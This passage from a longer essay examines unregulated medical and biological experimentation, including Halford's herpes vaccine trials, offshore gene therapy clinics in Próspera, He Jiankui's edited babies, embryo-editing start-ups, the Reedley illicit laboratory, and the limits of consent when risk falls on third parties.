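William Halford was a professor at Southern Illinois University (SIU) with a doctorate but no medical degree. He had made a vaccine from a live, weakened herpes virus, which he hoped would treat people who already had the disease. In 2011 he learned he had a rare nasal cancer. He thought he might not live through the years an FDA application would take, so he injected himself more than two dozen times. He also injected three members of his family, according to the Illinois Times, and a federal official later wrote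 that he had apparently tested the vaccine on at least 15 people besides himself between 2011 and 2014. Some of them received it in hotel rooms in Springfield, Illinois.

In 2015 Halford founded Rational Vaccines with Agustín Fernández, a Hollywood filmmaker. From April to August 2016, 20 people with herpes, mostly Americans and the rest British, flew to St Kitts, where they received three injections over three months in a house. No IRB had reviewed the trial, and the consent forms acknowledged that Halford was flouting FDA rules. The company offered to cover some participants' travel costs and to pay them another $500 if they finished the course.

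Rational Vaccines (2017) later stressed that 17 of the 20 participants had finished, and that everyone had received a validated consent form and clear procedures for reporting adverse events. KFF Health News spoke to five participants, whose accounts are hard to reconcile with the company's. A web developer in his twenties felt ill after one dose and did not go back. Halford told him it was a cold, but a year later he still had ringing in his ears and slurred speech. A woman from Colorado had numbness after her second dose and then a 30-day outbreak of herpes, and she said Halford removed her from the trial. Both said he stopped sending them questionnaires, although the consent form promised a year of follow-up. Trials usually look safe when they stop following the people who fall ill.

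Other participants were delighted. Richard Mancuso, who had 25 to 30 outbreaks a year before the trial, told the Illinois Times that he now has three or four. Halford had no untreated group for comparison, so neither the improvements nor the injuries can be firmly attributed to the vaccine. An American journal rejected his manuscript in December 2016, and one reviewer called it "partly a vision, partly science, and partly wishful thinking".

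St Kitts had rules for this kind of research, including an ethics committee that was supposed to vet it. KFF Health News' *St. Kitts Launches Probe Of Herpes Vaccine Tests On U.S. Patients* (2017) reports the island's health ministry as saying that nobody had approached the cabinet, the ministry, the chief medical officer or the medical board. Fernández said Halford told him he had spoken to local authorities. The former chief medical officer, Patrick Martin, said he had shut down another unauthorized site, for a stem cell product, around the same time. That suggests the island could enforce its rules when it knew about a breach. Kennedy at least had a local committee's approval for his operation, while Halford seems to have avoided review in both countries.

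Halford died in June 2017, a few months before the story broke, so the authorities could pursue only the people and institutions around him. Three recipients sued his company the following year. According to KFF Health News' *Participants In Rogue Herpes Vaccine Research Take Legal Action*, two of them had been in the St Kitts trial and the third had received injections in the Illinois hotels. The company moved the case to federal court (Law360, *Graham et al v. Rational Vaccines Inc*, 2018), where it was still pending more than four years later. The FDA opened a criminal investigation, and SIU handed over more than 2,000 documents under a federal subpoena. No charges had followed by late 2022, and SIU had heard nothing from the agency since 2018. The university had also paused its own inquiry at the FDA's request and was still waiting for permission to resume.

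The university kept its federal money too. In September 2022 the Office for Human Research Protections told SIU that it would face no sanctions, because it was "far from clear" that the university was responsible for what Halford did. SIU said he had worked secretly and outside his job. Yet the university shared the vaccine's patent and, by its own account, learned of the trial in October 2016. Six months later the dean of its medical school was an invited speaker at an event to promote a new investment in the company.

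Rational Vaccines is still in business. In February 2026 the Herpes Viruses Association, a British patient group, reported in *Update on RVx* that people could buy the three injections for $9,000 at a clinic in Honduras or €12,000 in Munich. It repeated a claim from the sellers' webinar that every patient had shown some improvement, which the people suing the company would dispute. The group's next post, *Another update on getting the Rational Vaccine* (2026), quotes a booking website that promises "13+ years of clinical data". If the sellers are counting from 2013, when Halford was injecting people in hotel rooms, they are advertising his unreviewed experiments as experience.

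### Gene therapy in Próspera

The Honduran clinic is the Global Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (GARM), which the Herpes Viruses Association places in Próspera, a charter city on the island of Roatán. Próspera began in 2017 as one of three Honduran zones for employment and economic development (ZEDEs), which can set many of their own rules. Pharmaceutical Technology reports that the city hosts more than 300 companies and offers business tax rates as low as 1%. Two of those companies sell or test gene therapies against ageing.

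Minicircle is headquartered in Austin, Texas. Its treatments use plasmids, rings of DNA that instruct the body to make more of a protein without changing the person's own genome. The first treatment raised levels of follistatin, a protein involved in muscle growth. Royle (2023), in *Bryan Johnson is being used as a human guinea pig*, reports that it cost $25,000 and that the company tracked 44 trial participants for three months. Minicircle said that participants took about 11 years off their "genetic age", but it had not published the data.

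The company's current trial is of klotho, a protein that declines with age. Mice that lack it age fast and die young, and mice that make extra live up to 30% longer. CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Injectable Klotho Plasmid Gene Therapy in Humans* reproduces the trial's public registration, number NCT07216781, which sets out a procedure in two countries:

1. Minicircle enrols 24 healthy volunteers aged 23 to 90. It excludes anyone who has had cancer, or any gene therapy in the past year, and volunteers must be "open to morphological change".
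2. Volunteers take baseline tests at the Apeiron Center in Austin, such as blood samples, questionnaires, memory and thinking tests, and measures of blood flow in the brain.
3. They travel to the GARM clinic on Roatán, where staff inject the plasmid into the fat of the abdomen.
4. They repeat the tests several times after the injection, and Minicircle compares the results with the baseline.

The registration states that the clinic is not under FDA jurisdiction and that only "non-treatment" assessments happen at the US site in Austin. If nobody there handles the drug, the trial probably needs no IND. But sponsors write their own registry entries, and registering a trial doesn't mean the FDA has accepted the sponsor's view of the law.

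The trial can provide only limited scientific evidence. Every volunteer gets the plasmid, so better scores on a repeated cognitive test could come from practice or expectations. The trial is also too small to rule out serious harm. If none of the 24 volunteers had a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 12%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In December 2025 the company began a similar trial of klotho and follistatin together, with 30 participants aged 50 to 80, according to CenterWatch's *Safety and Efficacy of Klotho and Follistatin Gene Therapy*.

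Minicircle planned to sell klotho without waiting for larger trials. BioNews, a genetics news service, reported in 2026 that the company had opened a waiting list and expected to offer the therapy that year in Honduras, the Bahamas and Panama. The company had published no results, and according to its website the data were being prepared for publication. The known safety evidence was limited and came partly from the founder, Mac Davis, who described dizziness and an altered sense of time after his own injection. BioNews also mentions a child with weak bones and growth problems whose rare disorder raised her klotho levels. In June GARM Clinic (2026) announced the success of a "Klotho Longevity Residency" at a resort on Roatán, where three klotho researchers spoke to 22 guests, but the announcement was promotional and contained no information about side effects.

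Unlimited Bio incorporated in Próspera in 2024. Its first product makes the body produce VEGF, a protein that helps form new blood vessels. Russia approved the therapy in 2011 for poor blood supply to the legs, and the company's chief executive, Ivan Morgunov, says this let it start selling in Próspera within six months. Unlimited Bio instead sells the therapy to people who want to age more slowly. Fight Aging!'s *Bringing Affordable VEGF Gene Therapy to Medical Tourism Clinics* reports that the celebrity Khloé Kardashian received it in Mexico, and Unlimited Bio's *VEGF now available on Bahamas* announces that a new GARM clinic in a superyacht marina offers it. Morgunov also planned a trial combining VEGF with follistatin in healthy people over 45, to start in January 2026 with results by April. He told Pharmaceutical Technology that he meant to go to market straight after the early-phase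 trials, without the large comparative trials that usually come before approval.

### What a home regulator can still reach

American courts and investigators can reach a company with staff, records and money in the United States. People injected on St Kitts could sue Rational Vaccines in Illinois, and Minicircle, based in Texas, would be exposed to similar claims. But the herpes suit was still undecided after four years, so suing offers little prompt help to someone with symptoms such as slurred speech. Unlimited Bio is harder to reach because it is incorporated in Próspera. Kennedy's company was in Georgia, but the only person injured was its founder, who did not complain.

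Export law could give regulators a strong way to act, but someone has to prove where the product came from. Halford told his partner that he had made the vaccine outside the United States but didn't say where. There was better evidence of what he did in the United States. One participant told KFF Health News that Halford gave him booster shots in Springfield after the trial, and SIU told federal officials that several doses were in his laboratory freezer. Kennedy's company assembled its electronics in-house, so someone probably carried them from Georgia to Belize, and export rules may have applied. Minicircle's registry entries don't state where it makes its plasmids, and any company can avoid the export issue by manufacturing abroad.

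State medical boards can do little through doctors' licences in these cases. Halford had no medical licence, a surgeon in Belize operated on Kennedy, and GARM treats people in Honduras. A board may have some authority over GARM's screening, because GARM Clinic promises medical evaluations by telemedicine in *Three-phase treatment offers patients with HSV infections an alternative* (2026). States generally treat a video consultation as taking place where the patient is, so a doctor in Honduras who assesses someone in Texas might need a Texas licence.

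**Advertising.** Offshore clinics have to find customers in rich countries, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make unsupported health claims to Americans. GARM claims a 50–90% reduction in herpes outbreaks in a press release that lists a Miami telephone number. Rational Vaccines announced "stunning reductions in herpes symptoms" based on the St Kitts trial, which it never published in a peer-reviewed journal. Of the six levers, this one seems to suit sellers best. It would not have affected Kennedy, who wasn't selling anything, and it can't stop a clinic that accurately describes its treatment as experimental. Publicity from customers is also harder to police than a company's own claims. Minicircle gave Bryan Johnson, a wealthy longevity enthusiast, his injection for free, and Davis said that what Johnson was giving the company was worth more than the price.

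**Foreign data.** When a company applies for approval, the FDA can reject data from trials that no ethics committee reviewed. This gives the company a reason to have its trials reviewed only if it wants to sell in the United States. Rational Vaccines apparently did. After Halford's death it repeated some of his animal studies, ran three preparatory studies through the FDA, and planned properly regulated trials in Britain and the United Arab Emirates. It estimated that a therapeutic vaccine could earn more than $5 billion a year. At $9,000 a course, an offshore clinic would need over half a million customers a year to match that. Even so, by 2026 people could buy the injections outside the United States without FDA approval. The FDA has less influence over Unlimited Bio, which is already selling its therapies in Próspera and whose chief executive doesn't believe the FDA would approve them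 on data from there. Kennedy wanted knowledge more than approval, and a journal published his results.

**Patients' cells.** The newest lever is control over material leaving the country. Some trials send American patients' cells abroad for genetic engineering and then return them to the patient's body. *FDA scrutinizing trials sending US patient cells to China* (Serebrov, 2025) reports that the FDA moved in June 2025 to halt trials that send cells to China or other adversarial nations, using its informed-consent rules after Congress had failed to act. None of the cases here would have triggered this action, because Halford injected a virus, Kennedy implanted a device, and Minicircle's plasmid works without removing anyone's cells. The action matters more as a precedent, because it suggests that the FDA can find authority over a foreign trial in a step that happens at home. Minicircle's volunteers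 take their tests in Austin, so the agency could try to argue that those tests and the injection in Roatán are one clinical investigation, though that would be a stretch.

### Competition between jurisdictions

A government that regulates lightly can gain companies, tax revenue and visitors, while most of the people who bear the risk may live elsewhere. Morgunov admits that most of Unlimited Bio's patients come from outside Honduras. When something goes wrong, the patient will often seek help at home, as Kennedy did. The host country therefore has little reason to tighten its rules, because it earns money from each injection while other countries pay for many of the complications.

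Companies can also choose among hosts. Thibault Serlet, who studies special economic zones and once worked for Próspera's founder, estimates that there are about 5,000 such zones worldwide. Most compete on tax and property rights, and Próspera adds permissive medical rules. If one host became stricter, a clinic could move its customers to another. The GARM clinic already has a branch in the Bahamas. Even strict drug laws may not keep these sellers out, since the herpes vaccine is on sale in the European Union. Some US states have begun to open access to experimental treatments under their own laws.

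Serlet thinks that such zones thrive when companies find regulation elsewhere overbearing. On that view, competition is useful because it shows a strict regulator the drawbacks of its rules. The FDA has become more flexible. It plans to approve individually tailored cell therapies for rare diseases and is willing to accept smaller studies. But Pharmaceutical Technology gives no evidence that Próspera prompted this, and Lubor Gaal, the chief financial officer of the RNA company Circio, doesn't expect rules for common conditions to relax much soon. Lax enforcement can also look like lax law from outside. The government of St Kitts had not offered Halford a permissive regime, and it seems to have gained nothing from the trial except embarrassment.

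Próspera's legal basis is in doubt. Honduras's Congress repealed the law behind the zones in 2022, and the country's Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. The company behind Próspera says that investment treaties and guarantees in the original law protect it, and it has brought an international claim against Honduras for nearly $11 billion. The city stayed open after the ruling, and a clinic there was taking foreign customers in early 2026.

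The dispute leaves it unclear whose rules apply to a patient's injection. If the zone's authority survives, a clinic can rely on Próspera's permission. If it does not, Honduran health law applies, and a clinic with only the zone's approval may have been working without valid permission. A patient seeking compensation might have to settle that question before a court would consider the injury. Minicircle would depend less on the outcome if it also sold in the Bahamas and Panama, as it plans to.

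### The companies' case

Morgunov also expects regulators to be especially unlikely to approve preventive therapies that aren't aimed at a widely recognized disease, so a company that wants to treat healthy people for ageing may have no realistic route to approval. He calls Próspera a "unique place where we can do such things on healthy individuals". Gaal replies that age is not a disease, and thinks combining gene therapies "sounds like science fiction" when even one is hard enough. Miguel Forte, who heads a cell therapy company, doesn't rule out combinations but would test them in well-controlled regulatory environments.

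If regulators have no route for such a product, offshore trials might produce the evidence that would justify creating one. This argument depends on companies running informative trials and publishing the results. Minicircle had not published its follistatin trial by the end of 2023, and it opened its waiting list without having published its klotho results. Unlimited Bio's combined treatment was to last two months, with success measured by ageing-related biomarkers, but cancer or organ damage could take years to appear. Christopher Gyngell, a bioethicist at the University of Melbourne, raises this concern about klotho and adds that people have died even in rigorously controlled gene therapy trials.

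Minicircle's gene therapy costs $25,000, far more than most people can afford, though its chief scientific officer, Walter Patterson, has said it is "made so that anyone in the world can have access to it". He has also said that most gene therapies cost more than $1 million. That comparison is misleading because the approved therapies went through trials that Minicircle has not attempted, and drug prices partly pay for those trials. Klotho's effect may last up to a year, so customers would have to keep paying to maintain it.

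The argument from consent is the most serious, and it is strongest for people who are sick. One of Halford's participants, who doesn't regret taking part, said, "When you feel like a disease has ruined your life, you become desperate." He knew that the FDA had not approved the vaccine, and it is not obvious that a regulator should have stopped him. But desperation also makes people easier to mislead. The woman from Colorado recalled that when she raised her symptoms with Halford and Fernández, Fernández kept telling her that she had signed the form and known the risks. She could not have known them, because nobody had done the studies needed to measure them.

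A healthy person who wants to live longer has less reason to hurry than someone who is ill. Johnson had his own scientists and a former FDA official question Minicircle before he accepted the injection. An ordinary customer has no such team and, without published results, must rely mostly on the seller's claims.

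## What changes when the risk falls on people who never agreed to it?

Zayner and Kennedy could defend their experiments by pointing out that they had risked mainly their own health, but someone who puts a child or a neighbour at risk cannot use that defence. A customer at the clinic on Roatán can refuse the injection. The twin girls born in China in 2018 had no say in being edited as embryos, and any children they have may inherit the changes. Residents of Reedley, a small city in California, also had no say when a company stored mice and vials labelled with the names of dangerous germs in a local warehouse.

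### How He Jiankui got round review

He Jiankui, who had trained in physics, was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and held large stakes in several biotechnology companies. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes how he recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, then edited their embryos to make the children resistant to the virus. He announced the birth of twins on YouTube on November 25, 2018, and a third edited child was born later.

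Review could have stopped him at several points. A grant would have subjected him to the funder's ethics rules, but provincial investigators found that he had used "self-raised funds", according to the KFF Health News press digest *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. He had also taken unpaid leave from his university early in 2018.

He Jiankui still needed a fertility clinic, and Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so his team sent other people to take the couples' blood tests. He claimed that an ethics committee at a private hospital in Shenzhen had approved the study in March 2017. The hospital denied reviewing it and said the signatures were forged, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. The South China Morning Post's *China's gene-editing 'Frankenstein' jailed for three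 years in modified baby case* reports that the court found he had also misled the doctors, who implanted the embryos without knowing they had been edited.

The parents agreed to take part, but they were poorly informed. Their consent form described the project as "AIDS Vaccine Research". Chen and colleagues note that He Jiankui did not tell them that washing the father's sperm before fertilization effectively prevents HIV transmission to the child, although his own team did this. The offer was also generous, with fertility treatment, care and daily allowances worth $40,000 in total, according to *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*. He did not enter the trial in a public registry until 17 days before the video, on November 8.

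He Jiankui's experiment did not produce the exact change he intended in either twin, and it altered their DNA in other places. Sperm washing had already dealt with the risk of infection from their father, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for almost no medical benefit.

### Who could have noticed

Pruitt could inject her own arm without telling anyone. To produce an edited child, she would need egg donors or patients, an embryologist, a clinic, a woman willing to carry the pregnancy, and an obstetrician. He Jiankui had to persuade or deceive all of these people, so his project could have failed at many more points than a self-experiment could.

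The institutions made little use of those chances. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, an article on research ethics in China, finds that neither the university nor the hospital had effective review before the trial or supervision during it. Scientists elsewhere knew more, as Chen and colleagues write that He Jiankui shared his intentions with many of his peers, several of whom later said they had advised against it. Rice University in Texas, where He had studied, was still investigating his former professor when the court sentenced He, according to MedCity News (2019).

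A scientist who hears about such a plan in confidence has no obvious person to tell, particularly if the work is in another country. They may also assume that a local ethics committee is handling it. If so, the forged approval probably reassured people outside the hospital too.

The official account, in which one ambitious man deceived everybody else, also suits the institutions around him. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* describes his support from political and scientific institutions as still unclear. The state had selected him for its leading talent programme, and the *People's Daily* website celebrated the births as a breakthrough before deleting the story. Chen and colleagues argue that the case reflects a climate that rewarded "world firsts", and doubt that later reforms have changed it.

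### China's response

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. His collaborator Zhang Renli received two years, and another, Qin Jinzhou, received a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*, an article on preventing rogue actors. China Daily reported that the authorities also banned people involved in the case for life from working in assisted reproduction and receiving research funding.

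The offence was "illegal medical practice", because making gene-edited babies was not itself a crime in China. The rules he had broken were mostly ministry guidelines with weak penalties or none. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, notes that the court relied on the defendants' lack of medical licences. Prosecutors would have found it much harder to bring that charge against a licensed fertility doctor for the same act. Liu also thought the sentence light, since similar conduct could bring up to 10 years in prison in Britain and 20 in France.

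China then passed laws it had lacked. Its Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. A criminal law amendment that took effect in March 2021 made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In 2023 the government extended its ethics review rules beyond medical institutions to universities and research institutes.

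These laws would make a repeat of the case easier to prosecute, but only if someone discovers it. Weak review is a separate problem, as deaths in Chinese hospital trials have shown. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a fatal treatment that a hospital approved before it had the results of toxicity tests in monkeys.

### The companies that want to edit embryos

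In 2025, three American start-ups emerged hoping to edit embryos that might become babies. Two closed by the end of that year or soon after.

Manhattan Genomics, in New York, announced its plans first. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR she wanted to work "in the light, with transparency" (Michigan Public, 2025). The company lasted about four months. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that Tie's co-founder, Eriona Hysolli, objected to a separately governed company of the same name in the Cayman Islands, though Tie says Hysolli had always known about it. Bootstrap Bio, in California, ran out of money. Neither had announced a scientific breakthrough, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), which summarized a Financial Times report in October.

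Preventive, a San Francisco company, was still active that month and had raised nearly $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reported that Preventive had been quietly working towards the birth of an edited child. The company says that it will first establish whether embryo editing can be safe and will not lower its standards to go faster. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening for $9,999 through more than 165 clinics, is funding research on heritable editing at Columbia University and hopes to sell such editing eventually.

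Tie started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. By September it was testing its technique on cells in New York, according to Stein's (2026) *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*. None of these companies has reported starting a pregnancy, but in June Tangermann (2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

### What the law says about where they work

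Editing an embryo in a dish is lawful in much of the United States if nobody implants it. Congress forbids federal funding for research on human embryos, so the work is privately funded and lacks the federal money that would be the main reason for the Common Rule to apply. The ban was meant to discourage the research, but it also means that the research that does happen gets less federal review.

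A pregnancy is a different matter. Congress has blocked it since 2016 through a rider, a short clause attached to the yearly spending bill. Scholastica, in an interview with a legal scholar, describes the result as a de facto ban. It works in four steps:

1. The FDA treats an edited embryo as a product that needs an IND before anyone implants it.
2. An IND normally takes effect after 30 days unless the agency objects.
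3. The rider forbids the FDA to review, or even acknowledge, an application that involves a heritable change, and treats the application as never received.
4. The 30 days therefore never start, and a clinic that went ahead would be using an unapproved product without an exemption.

The rider lapses unless Congress renews it. Its force also depends on whether an edited embryo is a drug or biological product, which no court has decided. Hank Greely, a law professor, told Stanford Law School in *The First Gene-edited Babies* that he would expect federal criminal charges against anyone who tried to make a gene-edited baby before it was legal, and that such a case might raise this question.

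Origin Genomics promises to work only in the United States, under an IRB, and describes itself as solely focused on research. But the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie points to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to some unapproved treatments, as a way round the federal limits. That plan looks weak because a state cannot cancel the federal rules on unapproved drugs, even if it declines to punish a doctor, and editing materials would almost certainly cross a state line.

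Going abroad would be simpler, and Bootstrap's founder, Chase Denecke, told the Financial Times that early customers might be couples who travel to countries with loose rules on fertility treatment. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Bootstrap also discussed holding trials in Próspera, but in adults. Max Berry, who co-founded another biotechnology company, told a meeting in California in 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three industry and scientific bodies for cell and gene therapy have called for a ten-year worldwide ban and estimate that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

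Few countries openly welcome heritable editing. Liu cites a survey of 39 countries in which 25 had banned it by law and four, including China, by guidelines, while nine had ambiguous rules. Ambiguous rules in a single country may be enough for a company to operate. Private contracts can bind a company overseas when public law does not. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the newer editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit heritable use in humans. Those terms would not stop a company that never took a licence and worked where the institute had no patent.

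American regulators would have little power over a couple who flew home pregnant after having an embryo edited abroad. Regulators could not undo the edit, and no sensible law would punish the child for it.

### A private laboratory without a grant

Risk to third parties is easier to picture in a laboratory, because germs spread. Suppose Pruitt, still in her garage, stops working on cholesterol and starts growing a microbe that can make people ill.

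Most American biosafety rules would not cover Pruitt. The NIH guidelines do not, because she receives no NIH money for her garage work. The standard laboratory safety manual, from the CDC and NIH, sets containment levels from 1, for harmless organisms, to 4, for the deadliest. It is advice that becomes binding mainly when a grant or contract requires it. Workplace safety law protects employees, and she has none. She would need federal permits to import infectious material or to move many plant and animal pathogens between states. A supplier might refuse to sell to a private address, and some DNA companies screen orders, but these are mostly the sellers' own policies.

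Anyone who holds a select agent must register, accept inspections and pass a security check with the FBI, although small amounts of the listed toxins are exempt. These rules came about partly because of Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio who used a false letterhead to order a dangerous bacterium by mail in 1995. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because owning the bacterium was not a crime. Congress ordered controls on shipments the next year and extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

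A separate criminal statute forbids keeping a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose can justify. That would cover someone planning an attack, but not a well-meaning but careless researcher. Many organisms that can infect people are not on the select agent list. Pruitt could lawfully grow some of them with poor equipment on a residential street, and nobody would have a duty to inspect her until something went wrong.

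The federal government has acknowledged part of this gap. In May 2025 an executive order directed the White House science office to devise a strategy for dangerous biological research done without federal funding, and to propose legislation if existing powers fell short. Local governments can also act. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required private as well as university laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines on genetic engineering since the late 1970s. Because the rule depends on where the work happens, Pruitt could not avoid it there by refusing a grant.

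### Reedley and Las Vegas

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, noticed a garden hose running out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found refrigerators, hundreds of mice, and workers in laboratory coats. The occupant, Prestige Biotech, was connected to a business that had sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. Many vials were labeled with the names of infectious organisms, while others had coded labels or none. The public learned of the laboratory in the summer of 2023.

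The officials who dealt with the warehouse used ordinary local powers. The city could enforce its building code and obtain a warrant, and the county could order the destruction of hazardous material. Federal help was limited. The CDC reported no sign of select agents, and a House committee later criticized it for relying on labels without testing the samples. State health officials were still removing the last materials in November 2026, according to KMJ's *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today* (2026).

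Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, the man behind the business, over the test kits. The charges included selling misbranded medical devices and lying to the FDA. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) describes him as convicted of operating the facility, but the case depended heavily on the sale of a product. If he had kept the same vials and mice but sold nothing, prosecutors would have had much less to charge him with. A judge had still not sentenced him in late October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

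In early 2026, while Zhu was in custody, police and FBI agents acting on a tip searched a Las Vegas house linked to him. The investigation in Reedley had not led anyone to the house in three years. In the garage, the officers found refrigerators and containers of unidentified liquids, and they sent samples to a federal laboratory.

Kevin Kiley and Jim Costa, members of Congress from California, responded to Reedley with the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act, which had not become law when agents searched the Las Vegas house. It would require sellers of highly infectious agents to record their customers, and set up a federal team to study the threat from illicit laboratories. The sales records would give investigators leads, but the bill would not make private laboratories register, so inspectors would still have no list of addresses to visit.

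Reedley was a commercial operation hiding from regulators, so it is weak evidence about skilled people who experiment alone. It is better evidence about detection, because the FDA already had authority over the tests and the warehouse still went unnoticed until Harper saw the hose. Participants in Halford's trial could complain and sue because they knew what he had injected, but the people living near the warehouse did not know they had anything to complain about.

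### Community laboratories

Most amateur biology is nothing like Reedley. Ikemoto (2017), in *DIY Bio*, cites a 2013 survey of 305 people in the field, most of whom had a university degree. Only 8% worked exclusively in home laboratories, and the majority used shared spaces such as Genspace in New York. Community laboratories generally work at the lowest containment level, with organisms that do not make healthy adults ill. Progress is often slow. Three German journalists needed months and €3,500 to build a home test that identified the fish in sushi.

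Delegates from amateur groups drafted two codes of conduct at meetings in 2011, one in Europe and one in North America. Both are short lists of commitments, including safety, transparency and peaceful purposes, with no penalties and no requirement to sign. A shared laboratory can enforce its own rules more effectively because it controls who enters and who uses the equipment, and other members can see what a person is doing.

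The movement's relations with the FBI started badly. In 2004, after the wife of Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, died, paramedics called to his home saw laboratory equipment and alerted the authorities. Kurtz used harmless bacteria in his art. Prosecutors charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. The bureau later tried a friendlier approach. Its agents visited community laboratories, attended their events and in 2012 hosted a conference for amateur biologists in California. The bureau wanted members who saw something worrying to know whom to call. The scientists who heard about He Jiankui's plans seem not to have known.

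There is no well-known case of a community laboratory infecting the public. The nearest thing to a documented biosafety failure came in 2017, when Bavarian authorities found disease-causing bacteria in CRISPR kits from The Odin, Zayner's company. The kits should have contained only a harmless strain. European health officials judged the risk to users low. Home laboratories have also caused other kinds of alarm. In July 2026 federal agents and hazardous materials crews examined a house in Irvine, California, after a report of a chemical odour. Robles (2026) reports in *Hazmat response tied to teen's garage lab in Irvine, California* that a teenager's garage laboratory had led to a similar response in the neighbourhood earlier that year.

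This record is good, but nobody has a duty to report accidents in private laboratories, and a mild infection in one member's family would probably never come to light. Shared laboratories may also be safe partly because cautious people choose to join them. Ikemoto argues that amateur biologists have adopted the norms of institutional science, which many of them learned in their day jobs, and have not developed a strong ethic of their own. If she is right, we can infer little from the record about someone who works outside both shared and institutional laboratories.

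### Why consent does not help

Autonomy is a good reason to tolerate risks that people impose on themselves. A competent adult may give up her own protection against harm, as Pruitt does when she injects her own arm. But she cannot give up other people's protection. Her autonomy is therefore no reason to let her grow a contagious microbe beside neighbours who have not agreed to the risk, and their autonomy is a reason to stop her.

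Endangering people without their consent cannot always be forbidden. Drivers do it every day, and a rule requiring consent to every risk would keep people at home. But drivers follow speed limits and licensing and insurance rules that other people set, and the pedestrians they endanger also benefit from roads. Pruitt would set her own limits. She would get the credit for a success, while other people would bear some of the harm from a failure, which makes her a poor judge of whether the risk is acceptable.

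Someone other than the experimenter should therefore weigh the risk to third parties, though not necessarily a federal agency. The NIH guidelines require a biosafety committee to include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. This representation is limited, and the neighbours of a university laboratory never get a vote, but they can find out that the committee exists, read its minutes and complain.

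Defenders of embryo editing have a better argument, because society already lets parents take risks for their children. Some couples are certain to pass on a serious disease to every embryo. Screening cannot help them, but editing might give them a healthy child who is genetically their own. Undark reports an estimate of fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States, though there are more such couples in parts of Africa and Asia. Everyone else at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can usually avoid it through screening, without editing. Berry drew the commercial conclusion at the California meeting, with a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement".

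Parental consent is supposed to serve the child. He Jiankui didn't explain to the couples in his experiment that they had a safe alternative, so their consent does little to justify what he did to the twins. Even well-informed parents could not know what they were agreeing to, because editing can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and a clinic can safely test only a few cells before implantation.

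An edited child can have a complaint about the experiment even if she would not exist without it. The twins whose embryos He Jiankui edited would probably never have been born otherwise, because Chinese rules barred their parents from fertility treatment. But if owing her existence to an experiment ruled out a child's complaint, almost any reckless experiment on an embryo would be excusable, provided that the child's life was worth living.

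The effects also go beyond one family. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that some parents would edit their children reluctantly, because others had done so or because of prejudice. His example was a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and is offered a way to change a future child's skin colour. It is hard to regard that parent's choice as free, even though it would be legally voluntary.

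Tristan Roberts already had HIV when he experimented on himself by injection, and he was not taking the standard drugs, which also prevent transmission. An adult may refuse treatment, and a sexual partner who knows the facts can decide what risk to accept. Consent can partly address the risk here because few people are exposed and the experimenter can ask each of them.

**A vaccine that spreads.** Suppose Pruitt makes a live vaccine, takes it alone, and sheds the weakened virus for two weeks. Her household could agree to that risk, but the other passengers on her bus could not, and one of them might have a weak immune system. Health authorities have accepted this kind of risk before. People who take the oral polio vaccine can pass the weakened virus to others, which often protects them and very rarely paralyses one. Nobody asked those contacts for permission. Public bodies approved the vaccine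 because they had evidence of how rare the harm was and could weigh it against a dangerous epidemic disease. The United States stopped using it in 2000, after the disease had stopped spreading there and the vaccine had become the main cause of the few remaining cases. Pruitt would have no such evidence, and nobody would be able to withdraw her vaccine.

In approved trials that infect volunteers on purpose, researchers usually quarantine them until they are no longer infectious. Pruitt could do the same by infecting herself and staying indoors, so that most of the risk would fall on her. That might be a reasonable defence for a familiar germ with a known infectious period. But she would also decide when it was safe to go out, possibly while ill and impatient to get back to work. If she became seriously ill, an ambulance crew would have to enter the house, perhaps without knowing what she had.

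## What has work outside review produced, and at what cost?

Doctors have infected themselves on purpose since at least 1767. Others have tried untested drugs, vaccines and procedures on themselves, and some of this work changed medicine. Defenders of self-experimentation often cite these discoveries, but this history is much harder to use as evidence about risk.

### Counting the self-experimenters

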